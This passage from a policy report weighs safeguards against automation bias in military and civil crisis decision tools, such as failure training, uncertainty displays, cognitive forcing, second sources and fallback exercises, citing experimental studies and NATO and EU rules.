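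The grades in the table reflect how directly researchers have tested each safeguard and whether the results agree.

| Safeguard | Grade | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Training with deliberate failures | Promising, but from very small experiments | Training time |
| Showing the age of the data | Argument from accidents | Almost none |
| Showing the tool's uncertainty | Mixed | Little, unless users learn to ignore it |
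| Requiring a judgement before the advice appears | Best tested, with conflicting results | Time and some rejected good advice |
| Prompting users to seek contrary evidence | Early results only | Time and extra information to read |
| A second independent source | Positive, mostly with novices | Another source to maintain |
| Time set aside for checking | Indirect | Fewer decisions per hour |

### Training with deliberate failures

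In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008) had 24 engineering students run a simulated spacecraft life-support system. An automated aid raised alarms, diagnosed faults and suggested repairs. The researchers warned all the students that the aid could fail, but only half saw it fail in training, when it did not report two of ten faults.

In the test that followed, the aid handled nine faults correctly and then missed the tenth. Of the students who had only received the warning, 80 per cent failed to notice in time, compared with 18 per cent of those who had experienced failures in training. The groups were small, so these figures represent about eight people out of ten and two out of eleven. When the aid missed another fault soon afterwards, 22 per cent of the warned group and 18 per cent of the trained group failed to notice in time. The warned group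 had learned almost as much from one missed fault as the others had from training, so the benefit of the training is that people first experience a failure there rather than in a crisis.

The training did not protect students against wrong advice. When the aid finally gave a false diagnosis, 74 per cent of them ordered the wrong repair, with almost no difference between the groups. Bahner and colleagues describe an earlier experiment with the reverse pattern. False diagnoses during training made students check diagnoses more carefully, but did not make them watch the system more closely while the aid was silent. A course for crisis staff would therefore need to include both missed warnings and wrong advice, such as a missile warning that never arrives and a recommended bridge that can't carry the load.

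A 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, concludes that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. The students' results are compatible with this conclusion if "prevent" means "eliminate". The students took the test on the same day as the training, so the experiment can't show whether the effect would last until the next crisis.

The comparison by Kahn and colleagues found fewer automation-bias errors among cadets than civilians, but it did not test a training course. The military evidence is therefore weaker than Defense One's headline suggests: *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds*. Michael Horowitz, one of the researchers, was more cautious, telling Defense One that such training "could be effective".

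### Showing how old and how uncertain the data are

Software can easily show the age of data by copying a record's date onto the screen, but the date helps only if someone has the time and authority to act on it. In the Minab case, planners would have seen from a visible date that the target entry was years old. However, if CNN's sources are right, commanders had such a warning and bypassed it.

Uncertainty is harder to show because the tool has to estimate it. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 studies, lists showing the AI's uncertainty among the methods that had no effect, based on a single study. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) reports earlier research in which people were less likely to over-rely on wrong answers containing a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but", though the effect depended on the phrase. The ambulance dispatchers in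 Uppsala and Västmanland made little use of their tool's confidence colours.

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports a better result from a trial in which 72 doctors received six written cases and recommendations from ChatGPT, half of which contained serious errors. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic light and an accuracy rating supplied by three other language models. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95 per cent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

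The trial tested the benchmark figure and the traffic light together, so it can't show which of them helped. Half of the cases contained errors, far more than a useful tool should make, so the gain in daily work would probably be smaller. The traffic light also turns green for a wrong answer if the other models share ChatGPT's mistake, for example because they all learned the same outdated fact.

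### Judging before the advice appears

Cognitive forcing makes people think before they can accept a system's advice, for example by requiring their own answer first or making them wait. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested it on 199 online participants, who had to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in a meal and choose a replacement. A simulated AI gave suggestions, a quarter of which were wrong.

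| Finding the right ingredient | Without AI | AI with an explanation | AI with forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Right answer when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Right answer across all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Forcing recovered less than half of the accuracy that people lost to wrong advice. It raised accuracy by 19 points on the quarter of questions with wrong advice but by only one point overall, so accuracy must have fallen by about five points on the rest. A drop that small could be due to chance, but *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) also describes forcing as reducing reliance on right advice.

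These rough figures show when forcing would be worthwhile. If *q* is the share of advice that is wrong, then

change in accuracy = 19*q* − 5(1 − *q*) percentage points.

Forcing improves accuracy when more than about 21 per cent of the advice is wrong. With a tool that is wrong 5 per cent of the time, it would lower accuracy by almost four percentage points. It could still be the better policy if following wrong advice did more than five times as much harm as rejecting right advice, which may well be true of an air strike but probably not of a lorry route. These figures come from a meal-planning experiment and should not be used to set military rules, but they show why the same rule should not apply to every recommendation.

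The more the participants trusted or liked a system, the worse they tended to do when its advice was wrong. A headquarters that chooses its software by user satisfaction could therefore choose the version that makes errors hardest to catch.

Forcing has not worked in every study. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study in which 373 people judged the risk of violence by psychiatric patients, and none of the three kinds of forcing tested reduced bias from AI recommendations. According to *Who Does What?*, some research has found that forcing can make automation bias worse.

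Asking people for a judgement first may also make them defend it. In an exploratory analysis of 27 participants in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), each extra point of confidence on a five-point scale was associated with 42 per cent lower odds of switching to the AI's answer. Someone who would otherwise switch half the time would switch about 37 per cent of the time. The association held after adjusting for whether the AI was right, so a confident officer might reject good advice as readily as bad.

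*Adjust for Trust* (2025) tested a more selective method, forcing a pause only when users reported high trust in the AI. Users relied on the AI more appropriately and were more accurate. Officers may not want to rate their trust repeatedly through the night, but software could use a long run of approvals as a rough substitute for those ratings.

### Contrary evidence and a second source

*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) distinguishes people who never look at the contrary evidence from people who see it and follow the tool anyway. Bahner's experiment included both kinds. Four-fifths of the students who ordered the wrong repair had not checked everything they needed to, while the rest had opened every reading that proved the aid wrong.

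Jovchevski and colleagues propose two tools to counter both problems. The first is questions that make users explain their reasoning, and the second is signals, called defeaters, that show why a recommendation might be wrong. If the system proposes a target, a defeater could be a note that the image is six years old, or a newer image that shows a football pitch in the yard. They make a philosophical case for these tools but do not test them, and they acknowledge that too many signals could overload users or become a formality.

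*Adjust for Trust* provides some experimental evidence that reliance and accuracy both improve when users see arguments against the AI's answer while their trust is high, and arguments for it while their trust is low. The method still has to produce a sensible counterargument, and a language model can't find signs that a school has replaced a barracks if the database contains none.

A second source can supply information the database lacks. Raees and Papangelis list second opinions among the methods with a positive influence, though 20 of the 22 studies they reviewed used novices. A colleague looking at the same screen adds little, so the second opinion needs to come from someone with independent information, such as a municipal engineer who inspected the bridge yesterday. In total defence, civil and military staff can often provide this check for each other if they have each other's phone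 numbers and permission to discuss the plan.

### Time set aside for checking

People check AI output less when checking is hard. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment with 2,784 participants, who were less likely to correct wrong AI suggestions when doing so took extra effort. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced over-reliance only if checking the answer was easier than working it out without the AI. Both results suggest that protected time for checking would help, but they don't measure its effect in a headquarters.

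The time needed for checks also limits how many decisions officers can make. If three officers can each spend 50 minutes an hour on checks, and each check takes five minutes, they can handle 30 recommendations an hour. If the software sends 60, the commander can add staff, raise the threshold for issuing a recommendation or let some recommendations wait. Otherwise the officers must skip half of the checks or spend half as long on each.

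### Why human approval alone is weak

Experience can help people reject bad advice, but even experts sometimes approve it. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists assessed mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestions were wrong, accuracy fell from 82 to 46 per cent among the most experienced radiologists and from 80 to 20 per cent among the least experienced.

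Laboratory studies may exaggerate over-reliance when participants have little reason to care. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found weaker or no evidence of automation bias in studies where experts performed tasks resembling their own work. The radiologists are an important exception, although they also used a simulated system that made more mistakes than a hospital should accept.

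An approver needs enough time, information from outside the tool, and authority to refuse:

P(error stopped) = P(enough time) × P(sees the error, given time) × P(refuses, given that they see it)

If the probabilities are 50, 60 and 80 per cent, the approval step stops 24 per cent of errors. Giving the approver complete freedom to refuse raises this only to 30 per cent, because the other two probabilities stay the same. If all three probabilities are 90 per cent, the step stops 73 per cent of errors.

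Organisations can weaken operators' authority to refuse a recommendation without removing it. Jovchevski and colleagues point out that if operators must write a long justification for rejecting a recommendation but none for accepting it, refusing becomes harder than accepting. They also cite research by Skitka and colleagues in which people made fewer errors of omission and commission when they were accountable for their accuracy or overall performance. A headquarters could ask officers for one sentence on what they checked, whether they accept or reject the recommendation.

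Kahn and colleagues concluded in a 2024 review that a human in the loop cannot prevent every accident, citing Tesla's Autopilot driver assistance as an example. In the first fatal US crash involving Autopilot, the driver was watching a film and had ignored several alerts. Tesla later recalled two million vehicles to add more controls and alerts, but the software update included no training. Kahn and colleagues recommend qualification standards for users, consistent design and regular revision of procedures.

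### A fallback exercise for a military staff and a civil agency

An exercise can test several safeguards together, including the fallback procedure. For example, a regional military staff and a county administrative board could use a shared tool to plan an allied brigade's move from a port. Before the exercise, experts would write four sets of ten decisions of similar difficulty and agree on acceptable answers. The organisers would separate the exercise data from live systems, put an observer in each organisation and choose a code word to stop the exercise if a real emergency occurs.

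| Stage | What the organisers do | What they measure |
|---|---|---|
| Normal use | Let both staffs work with the tool, which gives some wrong advice | Time, right decisions, wrong advice followed and right advice rejected |
| Removal | Switch the tool off without notice | Time until both staffs know, then the speed and accuracy of manual work |
| Corruption | Return the tool, but give three-day-old hospital bed totals today's date | Time until someone notices, decisions that use the old totals, and whether the warning reaches the other staff |
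| Restoration | Correct the feed and tell both staffs | Time to enter the manual decisions, conflicting plans, and right advice rejected out of lingering distrust |

The normal stage should last long enough for staff to settle into using the tool. An exercise that removes it after ten minutes would miss the trouble people can have when they return to manual work. In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) found this problem among people who had worked with the most automated aid.

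The order of the outage and the corrupted feed also matters, because staff who have just lost the tool will suspect everything it does when it returns. Half of the teams should therefore get the corrupted feed first. Some sessions should contain no corruption, so that the organisers can count false suspicions. Several counties should use the same material, so that the result doesn't depend on one county's staff.

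Suppose the teams get nine out of ten decisions right with the working tool, eight without it and five with the corrupted feed. Each decision takes 12 minutes manually and five with the tool. These invented results would support a rule of switching to the manual method as soon as a feed looks doubtful, unless the decision can't wait seven more minutes.

NATO already uses Maven to prepare its exercises. The published measurement plan from NATO's Allied Command Transformation lists possible measures such as the time needed to write incidents, the number of versions planners produce, response times, the workload of exercise staff and how much material they reuse. None of these would show whether a headquarters had noticed a false feed. Maven could also help write the misleading reports for a fallback exercise, and the organisers could then publish how many staffs caught them.

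### What the rules require

NATO's six principles for the responsible use of AI, adopted in 2021, are lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. Governability includes being able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. Bias mitigation mainly concerns software and data, so an organisation could follow that principle and still have staff who approve everything the system recommends.

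The 2023 American-led Political Declaration on military AI addresses over-reliance more directly. It asks states to train the people who use or approve military AI to understand its limits and reduce the risk of automation bias. It does not set a pass mark for this training or require a test in which the AI gives wrong advice.

On the civil side, the European Commission's chief scientific advisers made recommendations alongside the review by SAPEA. They call for a technical assessment of the risks of crisis tools and an inventory of those that national agencies may already be using. They also want authorities to consider what else the money for an AI tool could buy, and to train staff on both AI and non-AI tools.

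| Text | Binding? | Who checks? |
|---|---|---|
| NATO's principles | A political commitment | Members for their national systems, NATO for its own |
| Political Declaration | No | Each state that endorses it |
| European advisers' recommendations | No | Nobody, unless the Commission or governments act on them |

The EU's AI Act is legally binding, but it exempts systems used only for military purposes. Governments could make the voluntary promises enforceable by writing them into contracts. For example, a purchasing agency could withhold the final payment until the supplier and users had completed a corrupted-feed test.

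### Can a commander afford the delay?

An enemy who skips these safeguards may be able to act first, which is a good argument against a forced pause when a missile will arrive in two minutes. Jovchevski and colleagues accept that prompts for reflection need some spare time, and suggest using them earlier in an operation. Before the first alarm, an air-defence staff could agree on safe corridors for allied aircraft and practise with false labels. This preparation would have helped the Patriot crews more than a pop-up question seconds before firing.

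The forcing experiment also gives the objection some support, because it found no overall gain in accuracy to offset the extra effort. But the extra time needed depends on how many decisions a safeguard covers. If a staff handles 300 recommendations in a night, spending two more minutes on each would take ten hours of staff time. Limiting the extra checks to the 30 decisions that would be hardest to undo would reduce that to one hour. If 5 per cent of those 30 recommendations are wrong and the checks catch half of the errors, they would prevent an average of about three serious mistakes every four nights.

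Many safeguards take up time before the fighting starts rather than during it. In Minab, checking current satellite images before the war would not have slowed any decisions during it. Fast approval can also help the enemy. If a headquarters approves recommendations within seconds, an enemy who can corrupt one data feed may trick the headquarters into sending its own convoy down the wrong road.
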